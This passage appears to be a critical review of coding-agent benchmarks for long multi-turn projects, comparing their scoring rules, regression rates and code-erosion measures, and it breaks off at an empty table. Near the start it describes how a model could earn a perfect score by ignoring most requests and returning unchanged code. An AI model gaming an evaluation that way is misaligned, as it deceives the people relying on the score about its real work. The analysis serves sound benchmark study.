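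Running old tests after every change is still sound practice, and many professional projects already have tests a coding tool could use this way. The result is good evidence that models can often repair a regression when given the last working version. The abstract's claim that the gate consistently improves all models is too strong, because Ma and colleagues tried it on only two of the six.

### A perfect score for ignoring most requests

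The tests in the eight-turn study cover only the first request and the change to a class at the sixth turn. A model could therefore ignore the other six requests and still have a regression pass rate of 100% at every turn. It would only need to write a correct function, return it unchanged through the fifth turn, wrap it in a class at the sixth, and return that class unchanged for the last two.

The gate has the same weakness. After a rejected attempt to add caching, the model could return the last working program, which has no caching. That program passes all the tests that the rejected one failed, so the gate would accept it.

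The tested models did not generally behave like this. GPT-4o's programs grew from an average of 9 lines to 85, and DeepSeek-V3's from 15 to 163, so both models were clearly adding code, though line counts can't show whether the new features worked. The weakness matters more when comparing models. A model that adds only a minimal check at the second turn is less likely to break earlier behaviour than one that adds thorough validation, so a higher pass rate can come from doing less as well as from making changes more carefully.

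SR-Eval has the opposite gap, because it mainly tests the newest request. The eight-turn study also cannot test for stale behaviour, because no request withdraws an earlier one. It is still good evidence that the models of 2024 and early 2025 often broke working functions, because the original tests are extensive and the models worked on their own code.

### CodeChat-Eval: edits that should change nothing

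One way to score new requests without writing new tests is to ask for changes in how the code is written and have a language model judge whether they were made. Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026), in *CodeChat-Eval*, took this approach. (They are a different team from the Guo and colleagues who built CodeEditorBench.) They started from the same 542 exercises as Ma and colleagues, also with the extended tests. After the first answer, a simulated user makes nine requests, three of each kind:

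| Kind | What may change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | readability and style | remove the comments, use more descriptive variable names |
| Structural | the form of the code, with the same core logic | use a list comprehension, avoid deeply nested conditions |
| Semantic | the method of computation, with the same results | avoid recursion, use a binary tree |

The order is random. Since every request should leave the results unchanged, the original tests remain valid throughout.

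Even a simple request can lead a model to change what a function returns. The paper's examples include a function that removes odd numbers from a list and, separately, a request to reverse the order in which a loop goes through its items. If a model applies this request to the function by looping backwards and collecting the even numbers as it finds them, `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives `[4, 2]` instead of `[2, 4]`. To keep the result unchanged, the model also has to reverse the collected list.

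Guo and colleagues cite *CodeAlignBench* (Mehralian, Shar and colleagues, 2025) as the source of their requests. *CodeAlignBench* showed 30 developers pairs of correct programs for the same problem. The developers chose the one they preferred and wrote an instruction that would improve the other. The requests therefore reflect real preferences, but the developers did not write them while working on a project, and they do not come from real dialogues with language models, as Guo and colleagues say they do.

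Guo and colleagues removed 11 of these 169 instructions, such as a request to rename the function, because they would have changed the function's behaviour or clashed with the tests. During a session, a small language model checks whether an instruction fits the current code, so that the user doesn't, for example, ask to remove comments that aren't there. The model was right in 91 of 100 manually checked cases.

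### How long the programs stayed correct

Guo and colleagues measure correctness as the share of programs that pass every test at a given turn. They also calculate mean sustainable turns, the average number of turns from the start before the first failure:

$$\text{MST} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} ST_i$$

Here *N* is the number of sessions and *ST<sub>i</sub>* is the number of consecutive correct turns at the start of session *i*. Suppose one session is correct for all ten turns, another first fails at turn three, and the last fails at turn one. Their values are 10, 2 and 0, so the mean is 4. If the second session is correct again at turn four, its value is still 2.

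All eight models became less accurate over the ten turns. The falls in this table are relative to the first turn's score, so a model that drops from 80% to 60% has a fall of 25%:

| | Fall on HumanEval | Fall on MBPP | MST on HumanEval | MST on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 27.1% | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 19.2% | 24.4% | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.5% | 26.6% | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 33.8% | 42.9% | 5.1 | 3.8 |
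| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.4% | 56.4% | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 69.2% | 2.4 | 2.2 |

In absolute terms, the average of all eight models fell from 82.2% to 53.9% on HumanEval and from 74.6% to 43.8% on MBPP. (The paper's text attaches these averages to the wrong collections, as its figures for individual models show.)

Mean sustainable turns depends on both how often a model's first answer is correct and how well it preserves working code, because a session scores zero if the first answer is wrong. GPT-5 Nano lost a smaller share of its correct programs than GPT-5 did, but its mean is lower because fewer of its programs were correct in most turns. The relative fall in correct programs is the better measure of how well a model preserves working code.

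Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-V3's relative loss was about 13% in the eight-turn study and 23 to 27% in CodeChat-Eval. Llama-3.1-8B's was 58% in the eight-turn study and 67 to 69% in CodeChat-Eval. The losses are larger in CodeChat-Eval partly because its standard is stricter. A program that fails one test out of a hundred loses 1% of its score in the eight-turn study and all of it in CodeChat-Eval.

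The two studies' agreement on which model lost more is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same exercises and much the same tests. These exercises have been public since 2021, and a model may have memorised some of the solutions. Guo and colleagues argue that their sessions avoid this because the series of requests is new each time. The first answer can still come from memory, which would raise the starting score and make the later fall look steeper.

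### Which edits broke the code

Semantic requests broke correct programs most often. On average, 20.2% of previously correct programs on HumanEval and 23.2% on MBPP failed after a semantic edit. The rate for individual models ranged from 7.3% to 34.0%. This is unsurprising, because changing the method of computation replaces more of the working logic than renaming a variable does.

Guo and colleagues summarise the result as a 21% decrease in correctness, but the figure is the share of working programs that broke. It leaves out broken programs that an edit repaired, which were rarer. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had the highest repair rate, at 12.6% of failing programs. Repairs were most common after semantic requests, perhaps because a new method sometimes handles a case that the old one missed.

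The study also sorts requests by whether they add, remove or modify something, and finds the most regressions among requests to add. This result is less reliable because the study sorts requests by their verbs. Any instruction with "use" counts as an addition, even one to use a binary tree, though that change mostly replaces existing code.

### Following the instruction and staying correct

A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges only whether each edit did what the user asked, because the tests measure whether the program still works. A model that returned its first program unchanged would keep all its correct answers but get a very low instruction-following score, so CodeChat-Eval can detect this strategy, which earns full marks in the eight-turn study.

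Instruction-following declined much less than correctness. On HumanEval no model showed a statistically significant decline, and on MBPP only three of the weaker models did. Models seem to carry out single follow-up requests fairly easily. Mehralian and colleagues found that models followed an instruction more often when it came after the first program than when it was in the original prompt, with a median difference of 18 percentage points for Python. They did not test whether the programs still worked.

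Over all models and follow-up turns, the two scores combine like this:

| | Judged to follow the instruction | Judged not to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 16,668 | 3,955 | 20,623 |
| Failed | 13,497 | 4,898 | 18,395 |

Only 43% of the turns both fulfilled the new request and preserved the old behaviour. That figure is the closest thing in the data to a measure of context preservation, but the paper doesn't report it for each model.

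The correlation between the two scores is only 0.089, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Guo and colleagues conclude that the loss of correctness is a separate weakness, not a side effect of ignoring instructions. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. The judge was right in only 75% of the 100 cases checked manually, and random errors at that rate would hide much of any real relation.

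The table also records whether a program works at each turn, not whether that turn broke it. If a semantic edit breaks a program at the third turn and the model then spends six turns renaming variables and tidying comments exactly as asked, all six count as failures in which the model followed the instruction, even though none of them caused the failure. Counting only the turns at which a working program broke would exclude these inherited failures.

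The judge also checks only whether the code follows the latest request. If the user asks for all comments to be removed and the model puts some back three turns later, it loses no points as long as the new edit follows the latest instruction and the program still passes its tests. CodeChat-Eval therefore tests whether the function keeps its original behaviour, but not whether the code still follows the user's earlier refinements.

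## EvoCode-Bench: an agent maintaining its own project

EvoCode-Bench, from May 2026, tests both old and newly requested behaviour on whole projects, whereas the eight-turn study and CodeChat-Eval only rerun old tests on short functions. A coding agent builds a program and keeps working on it for 5 to 15 rounds. After each round, the program must pass tests of every requirement still in force. The requirements change, the agent works on its own code, and the tests are cumulative, so the benchmark meets all three conditions for testing context preservation.

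### Requests that extend, correct or contradict

The benchmark has 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total. Each task runs in one container (an isolated environment with its own files and software) and one agent session, so the agent's code, installed packages and conversation carry over from round to round.

Shen and colleagues label each request as an extension, a correction, a conflict or a mix of these. For the shop function, adding a discount would be an extension, and changing how the total is rounded would be a correction. Replacing the discount with free delivery would be a conflict, because it overturns an earlier rule. Of the 227 rounds, 110 include a correction or a conflict.

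The tasks also differ in where the requirements appear. In 16 tasks, the first request is detailed and the follow-ups are short, so the agent has to work out the details from the conversation and the code. Six tasks spell out the required behaviour in every round. The other four keep the requirements in a project file, and a request may mention only that the file has changed.

Two agents can design the same program differently, so the tests run the program and check its output, not its source code. Two reviewers checked whether a competent solution that differed from the reference could pass. The reference solution had to pass every round.

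### Fifteen rounds on one data tool

One released task asks for `dpipe`, a command-line tool that reads tables of data, checks and transforms them, and produces identical output every time it runs on the same input. Several of the requests concern checksums, short codes computed from data that reveal whether the data has changed:

| Round | Request | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build the tool | extension |
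| 5 | Stop storing checksums in separate files; put them in the manifest (the list of output files) and compute them with a different algorithm, BLAKE2b | conflict, extension |
| 7 | Correct the record of which files fed into which results, and add operations on dates and times | correction, extension |
| 10 | Replace the manifest field `blake2b` with two fields, `checksum` and `algorithm`, and add a command that compares two manifests | conflict, extension |
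| 12 | Correct the default way of rescaling numbers, and add rounding | correction, extension |
| 15 | Use another algorithm for the checksums of individual rows, and add a way to tag rows | conflict, extension |

An agent can fail the last round even though the request seems to need only a small edit. Its program might break the rescaling rule from round 12, which would be a regression, or go back to writing the separate checksum files abolished in round 5, which would be stale behaviour.

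*Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, an article about the benchmark, describes how the tests change along with the requirements. In another task, the agent writes a tool that builds software from several parts. At first, if one part fails, the tool must keep building any parts that don't depend on it. From round 5, the tool must instead start nothing new after a failure unless the user adds the option `--keep-going`. The tests for handling failures are updated to match, and the tests for other features stay the same.

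### MT@4 and SR

Shen and colleagues use fail-stop scoring, which ends a run at its first failed round and counts all later rounds as zero. Each agent attempts every task four times from the beginning. Let *r<sub>t,a,i</sub>* be 1 if attempt *a* at task *t* passes round *i*, and 0 otherwise. With *T* tasks, and *N<sub>t</sub>* rounds in task *t*, the main score is

$$\text{MT@4} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\max_{a \le 4} r_{t,a,i}$$

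Since a run can't resume after a failure, this is the share of rounds that the agent's longest run on each task completed, averaged over the tasks. If four attempts at a five-round task pass 2, 0, 3 and 1 rounds, the agent scores 3/5 on that task.

The second score, SR (single round), is the share of all 227 rounds that the agent passes when it starts from reference solutions instead of its own earlier work. Before each round, software applies the reference solutions for all earlier rounds, and the agent gets one attempt at the new request. A third figure, completion, is the share of tasks that the agent finishes in at least one of its four attempts.

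### Results for 13 agents

These are the results for some of the agents, in percent:

| | MT@4 | SR | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6 | 56.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7 | 46.7 | 11.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 1.9 | 23.8 | 0.0 |

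For 12 of the 13 agents, SR is 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4. The exception is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with an SR of 7.9 and an MT@4 of 17.3. Shen and colleagues point out that most of its multi-round failures came in the first round, but this doesn't explain its low SR. A technical fault in its single-round runs seems a more likely cause.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on SR and third on MT@4, which Shen and colleagues present as a sign that the two scores measure different things. The change in ranking is weak evidence for this. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.7 on SR by five rounds out of 227, and Opus 4.7 finished 11 tasks while Opus 4.6 finished 9. The two models also ran with different reasoning settings.

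Averaged over all the agents, 46.7% of tasks were still passing after round 1, 21.3% after round 5 and 7.7% after round 10, though only five tasks last that long. All 13 models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which would probably get further.

### How stronger and weaker agents fail

Weak agents mostly failed early. Among the six agents with the lowest MT@4, 57.4% of failed runs ended in the first fifth of the task. The figure was 29.4% for the middle four agents and 14.4% for the top three.

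Missed requirements were the main problem in every group, but agents that lasted longer had more chances to fail in other ways. At round 2, regressions made up about six of the top group's 17 labelled failures. At round 5, stale behaviour made up about five of the middle group's 22. These numbers are small, and the pattern is clearer when the failures are sorted by type of request:

| Type of request | Missed requirement | Regression | Stale behaviour |
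|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | 90.1% | 2.4% | not reported |
| Correction | 84.8% | 11.2% | not reported |
| Conflict | 72.3% | 6.4% | 14.9% |

Regressions are a small minority of failures in all three rows, although *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* calls them "the real bottleneck". The definitions leave some doubt about this, since a "missed requirement" can also be an older one that still applies. A language model assigned the labels, and Shen and colleagues then reviewed them.

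The average MT@4 was 50.1 on the four tasks that came with a requirements file and about 21 on the others. The article misreads this result when it reports that agents more than doubled their success by keeping a written list of requirements. The benchmark supplied the file, and those four tasks may have been easier.

### What fail-stop scoring does to the gap

Shen and colleagues conclude that accumulated code "drives much of the multi-turn drop", but fail-stop scoring lowers MT@4 even if an agent's earlier code does no harm.

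Suppose an agent passes each round with probability *p*, whatever happened before. It gets credit for round *i* only if it has passed all *i* rounds so far, which has probability *p<sup>i</sup>*. On a ten-round task, its expected score is

$$\text{One attempt} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p^i \qquad\qquad \text{Best of four} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left[1-(1-p^i)^4\right]$$

With *p* = 0.9, a single attempt averages 59%, although the agent's SR would be 90%. Four independent attempts raise the score to 94%, slightly above SR, so the extra attempts could make up for the strict scoring if real attempts were independent.

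An agent's four attempts at a task are far from independent. In round 1, all four attempts passed in 31.4% of agent-task pairs, all four failed in 53.3%, and results were mixed in 15.3%. An agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so extra attempts help much less than they would if attempts were independent. If all four attempts always stopped at the same round, the best of four would score no higher than a single attempt.

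These two extremes give a rough range for the MT@4 to expect if earlier code did no harm. The estimates below use each agent's SR as its chance of passing any round and assume nine rounds per task, close to the real average of 8.7:

| | SR | Expected MT@4, attempts all stop at the same round | Expected MT@4, independent attempts | Actual MT@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 33 | 69 | 54.0 |
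| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 30 | 64 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 37 | 74 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.4 | 14 | 35 | 30.6 |

Eight of the 13 agents score within their range, including the seven with the highest MT@4. For these eight, the scoring rule alone could produce the whole gap. MiMo scores above its range, and the four weakest agents score slightly below theirs.

The first round probably explains those four low scores. It requires a substantial program, and agents passed it only 46.7% of the time even when the best of four attempts counted. In rounds 3 to 8, agents starting from reference code passed 52 to 57% of rounds with one attempt. First-round failures also account for much of the overall gap. By round 5, 78.7% of agent-task pairs had a score of zero, and about two thirds of these had never passed round 1. Their own earlier code can't have caused those failures, because agents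 have none in round 1.

### The evidence that earlier code does harm

Shen and colleagues offer several controls. They note that MT@4 is higher than SR in round 1, thanks to the extra attempts, but lower from round 2 on. SR also stays steady over the middle rounds while the MT@4 pass rate keeps falling. Neither pattern isolates the effect of earlier code. Under fail-stop scoring, a run that has stopped never passes another round, so the pass rate for a fixed set of tasks can only fall or stay level.

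In the study's most direct comparison, agents that started from the reference code could solve 57% of failed rounds. This covers 21,234 failed rounds, but the study counts only 3,342 failed runs, and each run stops at its first failure, so most of the "failed" rounds were apparently never attempted. The counts by round support this, rising from 886 in round 1 to 2,931 in round 7 even though fewer runs reach the later rounds. The 57% mostly shows that agents can solve later requests about as often as SR already indicates.

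A better clue is how often agents passed a round after passing the one before. Dividing each round's MT@4 pass rate by the previous round's gives an estimate:

| Round | Pass rate (%) | Share of the previous round's successes that continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | |
| 2 | 36.4 | 78% |
| 3 | 26.9 | 74% |
| 4 | 22.8 | 85% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 93% |
| 6 | 18.8 | 88% |
| 7 | 17.2 | 91% |

(One task ends after round 5, which slightly affects the figure for round 6.)

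The rates in the last column rise after round 3, so they show no sign that the agents' code becomes steadily harder to work with. Part of the reason for the rise is that weak agents and hard tasks drop out early. Those that remain also have up to four attempts, so these rates can't be compared directly with the top three agents' average SR of 76.7%.

The gap between the scores is good evidence that an agent able to handle most single requests often can't finish a long project, which matters to users whatever the reason. It is only weak evidence that the agent's own code is to blame. The regressions and stale behaviour in the labelled failures are more convincing evidence of that, but they are a minority of those failures.

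Measuring the effect properly would require giving the same agent the same request on different starting code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) does this with human code, agent code that has passed its tests, and unverified agent code. Comparing the first two would show whether agent-written code is harder to extend even when it works.

### Why stop at the first failure?

The argument for fail-stop scoring is that a failure is easy to interpret when the program worked until then. If the run continued, a broken build in round 3 might make every later round fail, and the score would mix the ability to maintain a working program with the ability to repair a broken one. Shen and colleagues also considered continuing from the reference solution after each failure, but rejected this for the main score because later rounds would no longer depend on the agent's own work.

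Fail-stop scoring is unrealistic in that real users don't usually abandon a project at the first bug. A round fails if any check fails, and *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* reports that agents often passed more than 80% of the checks in failed rounds. The scoring also can't show whether an agent would have fixed its mistake a round later.

### EvoWeb: patient and impatient users

By contrast, *EVOWEB* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, October 2026) runs every request regardless of earlier failures, then calculates how far users with different levels of patience would have got. It has 32 web applications with ten requests each. A language model wrote the follow-up requests based on features of real websites, and people reviewed them.

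In one application for managing a page of links, the sixth request is for a button that pins a link to the top of its group. After each follow-up request, an AI agent operates the application in a browser and runs five tests. Three check the new feature, for example that an unpinned link returns to its old position. Another checks that the new feature works with an earlier feature, in this case a preview that must show the links in the same order. The last repeats a test from an earlier request. Each test scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average is the request's accuracy. The coding agent never receives the results.

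Suppose three requests have accuracies of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9. A user whose minimum standard is 0.6 or lower stays for all three, which gives an average of 0.83. A stricter user leaves after the second request, so the third counts as zero and the average is 0.53. The main score, Grade, is the mean of these averages over all minimum standards from 0 to 1, which here is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.71.

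In general, let *a<sub>r</sub>* be the accuracy of request *r*, and let *m<sub>r−1</sub>* be the lowest accuracy on any earlier request (with *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1). For *R* requests,

$$\text{Grade} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r\, m_{r-1}$$

A related score, Survival, is the average number of requests before a user leaves, again over all standards. Some of the 14 models' results show how much the stopping rule matters:

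| | Stopping after any imperfect request | Grade | Average accuracy, never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.208 | 0.694 | 0.897 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.164 | 0.684 | 0.854 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.173 | 0.503 | 0.774 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.069 | 0.277 | 0.708 |

Fable 5 leads in all three columns, with a Survival of 7.3 requests out of ten. Qwen3.8 is ninth on Grade but second under the strictest rule. This difference in rank may be partly noise, because seven models score between 0.13 and 0.18 under that rule and Qwen3.8 ran only once. The drop from 0.897 to 0.208 for the same Fable 5 runs is much less likely to be noise, and it shows that a fail-stop score can be very low for an agent whose work is mostly correct.

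EvoWeb also collects evidence about regressions that a fail-stop benchmark can't. When the browser agent repeated earlier tests after a later request, 94.8% of those that had passed did so again, and 21.0% of those that had failed now passed in full. Coding agents therefore sometimes repaired a feature without being told it was broken. Some of these changes are probably scoring errors, since human annotators agreed with the browser agent's score in 87.7% of 300 test runs. EvoWeb repeats only one old test per request, so it can miss regressions that EvoCode-Bench's cumulative tests would catch.

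Making features work together was harder than preserving them. For the eight models in this comparison, Nukrai and colleagues report an average Grade of 0.58 on repeated tests alone, 0.55 on tests of new features and 0.51 on tests that combine new and old features. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models, often gave each page its own copy of the data, so a record added on one page never appeared on pages built later.

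Grade has its own bias, because an early mistake lowers the score far more than a late one. An agent with an accuracy of 0.5 on one request and 1.0 on the other nine gets a Grade of 0.50 if the flawed request comes first and 0.95 if it comes last. A scoring error by the browser agent on the first request has the same outsized effect.

### StaminaBench: how many turns until failure

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fail-stop rule but uses the length of the run as the result. The agent builds a server that stores records, such as users and orders, and lets other programs read and change them over the web. It then receives up to 100 change requests, each combining five smaller changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new kind of record. Software, not a language model, generates the tests from the current specification, so a run could in principle continue indefinitely.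 The longest runs produced about 6,000 lines of code.

Sobal and colleagues tested seven open models in six harnesses on the same 20 series of requests. Without feedback, the best combination, GLM-5 in a harness called Mini-SWE, lasted an average of 6.2 turns, counting the initial build. Retries helped enormously, but only with useful error messages. These are the averages for GLM-5 in another harness, OpenCode:

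| | Turns passed |
|---|---|
| No retries | 4.5 |
| Two retries per turn, told only that tests failed | 10.7 |
| Two retries per turn, with detailed error messages | 57.0 |

The error messages come from the tests used for scoring, so the agent in the last row has an unusually complete set of tests to work from.

The difference would also look smaller as a pass rate. If the chance of success were the same at every turn, an average of 4.5 turns would correspond to passing about 82% of turns, and 57 turns to passing about 99%. When an agent is already reliable, a small drop in its failure rate adds many turns to its average run. Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents pay less attention to their instructions as the conversation grows, but a constant failure rate would produce the same averages, so run length doesn't show whether the work gets harder.

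The harness affected the results as much as the model did. With retries and detailed messages, GLM-5 lasted 57.0 turns in OpenCode but 15.1 in Mini-SWE. A third harness, OpenHands, raises an error if the agent sends the same message four times in a row, which ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs there. Nemotron Super ended 11 of its 20 OpenHands runs by accidentally shutting down the harness along with its own server. Both kinds of run count as failures even if the code was sound.

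The study includes no closed models because of the cost, which Sobal and colleagues estimated at about $22,700 for GPT-5.5 in a single harness. The low scores without feedback are therefore for the open models of early 2026, not the strongest agents available.

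## SlopCodeBench: code that passes tests but becomes harder to extend

EvoCode-Bench, EvoWeb and StaminaBench test only a program's behaviour. But two programs that behave identically can differ in how much work the next request takes. Suppose the shop's 10% discount applies to order totals, receipts and refunds. One agent writes a single discount function and calls it in all three places, and another copies the calculation into each. Both programs behave correctly, so both pass every test. When the shop raises the discount to 15%, the first program needs one edit and the second needs three, and if the agent misses one, the receipts may disagree with the totals.

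*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure this kind of damage. ("Slop" commonly means low-quality AI output in large quantities.) The benchmark tests a program after every request and also scores its code for structural erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few large functions, and verbosity, the share of code that is duplicated or needlessly long. Both scores usually get worse as agents extend their programs. There is much less evidence that a bad score makes the next request more likely to fail.

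### An agent alone with its own program

The current version has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints, with three to eight checkpoints per problem. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, covered 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, so its scores aren't comparable with the ones reported here.

At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the files it left behind at the previous one. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the specification, *y<sub>i</sub>* the workspace and π the agent, then

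$$y_i = \pi(x_i,\ y_{i-1})$$

where *y*<sub>0</sub> is empty. The agent starts each checkpoint in a fresh container with no record of its earlier conversation.

The specifications describe only outward behaviour, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures, and it never sees the tests. Orlanski and colleagues argue that prescribing function names would give the agent part of the design.

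One problem, `code_search`, asks for a tool that searches source code:

| Checkpoint | Request |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or for text patterns |
| 2 | Add JavaScript and C++ |
| 3 | Match code by its structure, with placeholders for parts that may vary |
| 4 | Add selection rules and automatic fixes |
| 5 | Add Go, Rust and Java |

An agent that builds assumptions about Python into its search code at the first checkpoint has to rework that code at the second and again at the fifth. If it keeps language-specific code separate, it can mostly add new code without changing what it has already written.

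The second request also replaces part of the first. At checkpoint 1, the tool ignores all files that aren't Python, and a search rule with no specified language applies only to Python. From checkpoint 2 on, the same rule applies to all three languages.

In one published solution, a single function had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint. It had a branch for each kind of search rule, followed by more branches for each way of finding a match.

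### Computing erosion and verbosity

Erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. Orlanski and colleagues combine this with the function's length in source lines of code (SLOC) to get its "mass", and erosion is the share of all mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10:

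$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)} \qquad\qquad \text{Erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with CC} > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

Suppose the shop's program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `print_receipt` | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| `order_total` | 11 | 36 | 11 × 6 = 66 |

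Only `order_total` is above the limit, so erosion is 66/112, or 0.59. With one fewer `if`, `order_total` would have a complexity of 10 and erosion would be 0. A single line can therefore change the score a lot in a small program.

For verbosity, software searches the code for 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once, and for blocks that duplicate other code:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that match a wasteful pattern or are duplicates}}{\text{all lines}}$$

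A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 60 wasteful lines and 30 duplicated ones, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is (60 + 30 − 10) / 200 = 0.40.

### Three solve rates

SlopCodeBench reports three solve rates, each the share of all 196 checkpoints at which the program passes a particular set of tests:

| Tests the program must pass | Strict | Isolated | Core |
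|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the new specification states or shows | yes | yes | yes |
| Error handling and further hidden cases for the new specification | yes | yes | no |
| All tests from earlier checkpoints | yes | no | no |

Only the strict rate includes tests from earlier checkpoints. It penalizes a failure slightly less than fail-stop scoring does, because the run continues and an agent that repairs its mistake can pass a later checkpoint.

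These are results for some of the models, with solve rates in percent. The first five rows come from the paper, which covers 15 models, and the last four from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, as it stood in November 2026. (Snorkel AI, a data company, supports the benchmark with a grant.)

| | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
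| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2 | 26.0 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 40.3 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 28.1 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3 | 32.1 | 70.9 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

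GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate in the paper, but none of the 15 models solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests at 131 checkpoints, all the new tests at 55, and all tests, old and new, at 29. So at 76 checkpoints the program did what the specification explicitly described but failed a less obvious case, and at 26 it failed only earlier tests. The low strict rate is due more to missed details in the newest request than to trouble with old behaviour. The 26 aren't necessarily regressions, because a test that never passed also counts as a failure at every later checkpoint.

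Later models have barely improved the strict rate. GPT-6 Astra strictly solved 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5, even though models made large gains on many other benchmarks in 2026. The leaderboard did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Progress may be slow partly because some hidden tests require details that a competent programmer couldn't infer from the specification. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed the tests for this problem, but the audit of EDIT-Bench shows that a review can miss such faults.

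The leaderboard's verbosity figures may also be unreliable. It lists GPT-6 Astra with a verbosity of 0.16 but wasteful patterns in 83% of lines. By the leaderboard's own definitions, verbosity can't be lower than that share, so at least one column must measure something other than what its definition describes.

### How the code changed

Erosion increased from start to end in 77% of runs, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Almost all of the increase in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

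One of the worst cases is Claude Opus 4.7's program for `forge`, a command-line tool that manages computing resources. At the first checkpoint, its main function had 38 lines and used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The model had replaced the library code with its own loop, which handled each of seven options with two nearly identical branches, one for each way of writing the option (such as `--role admin` and `--role=admin`). A short helper function could have replaced all fourteen branches.

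The share of programs that passed the core tests also fell, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The untidy code may not have caused the drop in pass rate, since later requests may be harder and a run that crashes counts as a failure at all remaining checkpoints.

### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same scores to 473 open-source Python projects, with up to 30 commits from each project's history:

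| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The difference in level is large, and it does not depend on how popular a project is. Projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) scored about the same as those with more than 10,000. In *If coding is solved, what now?*, an article from the software company Earendil, Sebastian (2026) reports similarly high scores for some of his own AI-written projects, with verbosity up to 0.4 and erosion up to 0.75.

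The difference in speed is less certain because the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a whole set of features, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain a day's work or a year's. Verbosity also rose in most human projects, so growing duplication is not unique to agents. Duplication is also not always a sign of neglect. The widely used `transformers` library has a verbosity of 0.45, above the agents' average, mainly because it keeps separate code for each family of models. A better comparison would have people and agents extend the same programs through the same checkpoints.

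### Asking for better code

The main results come from a very plain prompt. It tells the agent to implement a program that fully meets the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for quality. "Anti-slop" lists things to avoid, such as huge functions, needless checks and deep nesting, while "plan-first" asks the agent to plan, write a simple solution and then tidy it up. Here are the results for GPT-5.5:

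| | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
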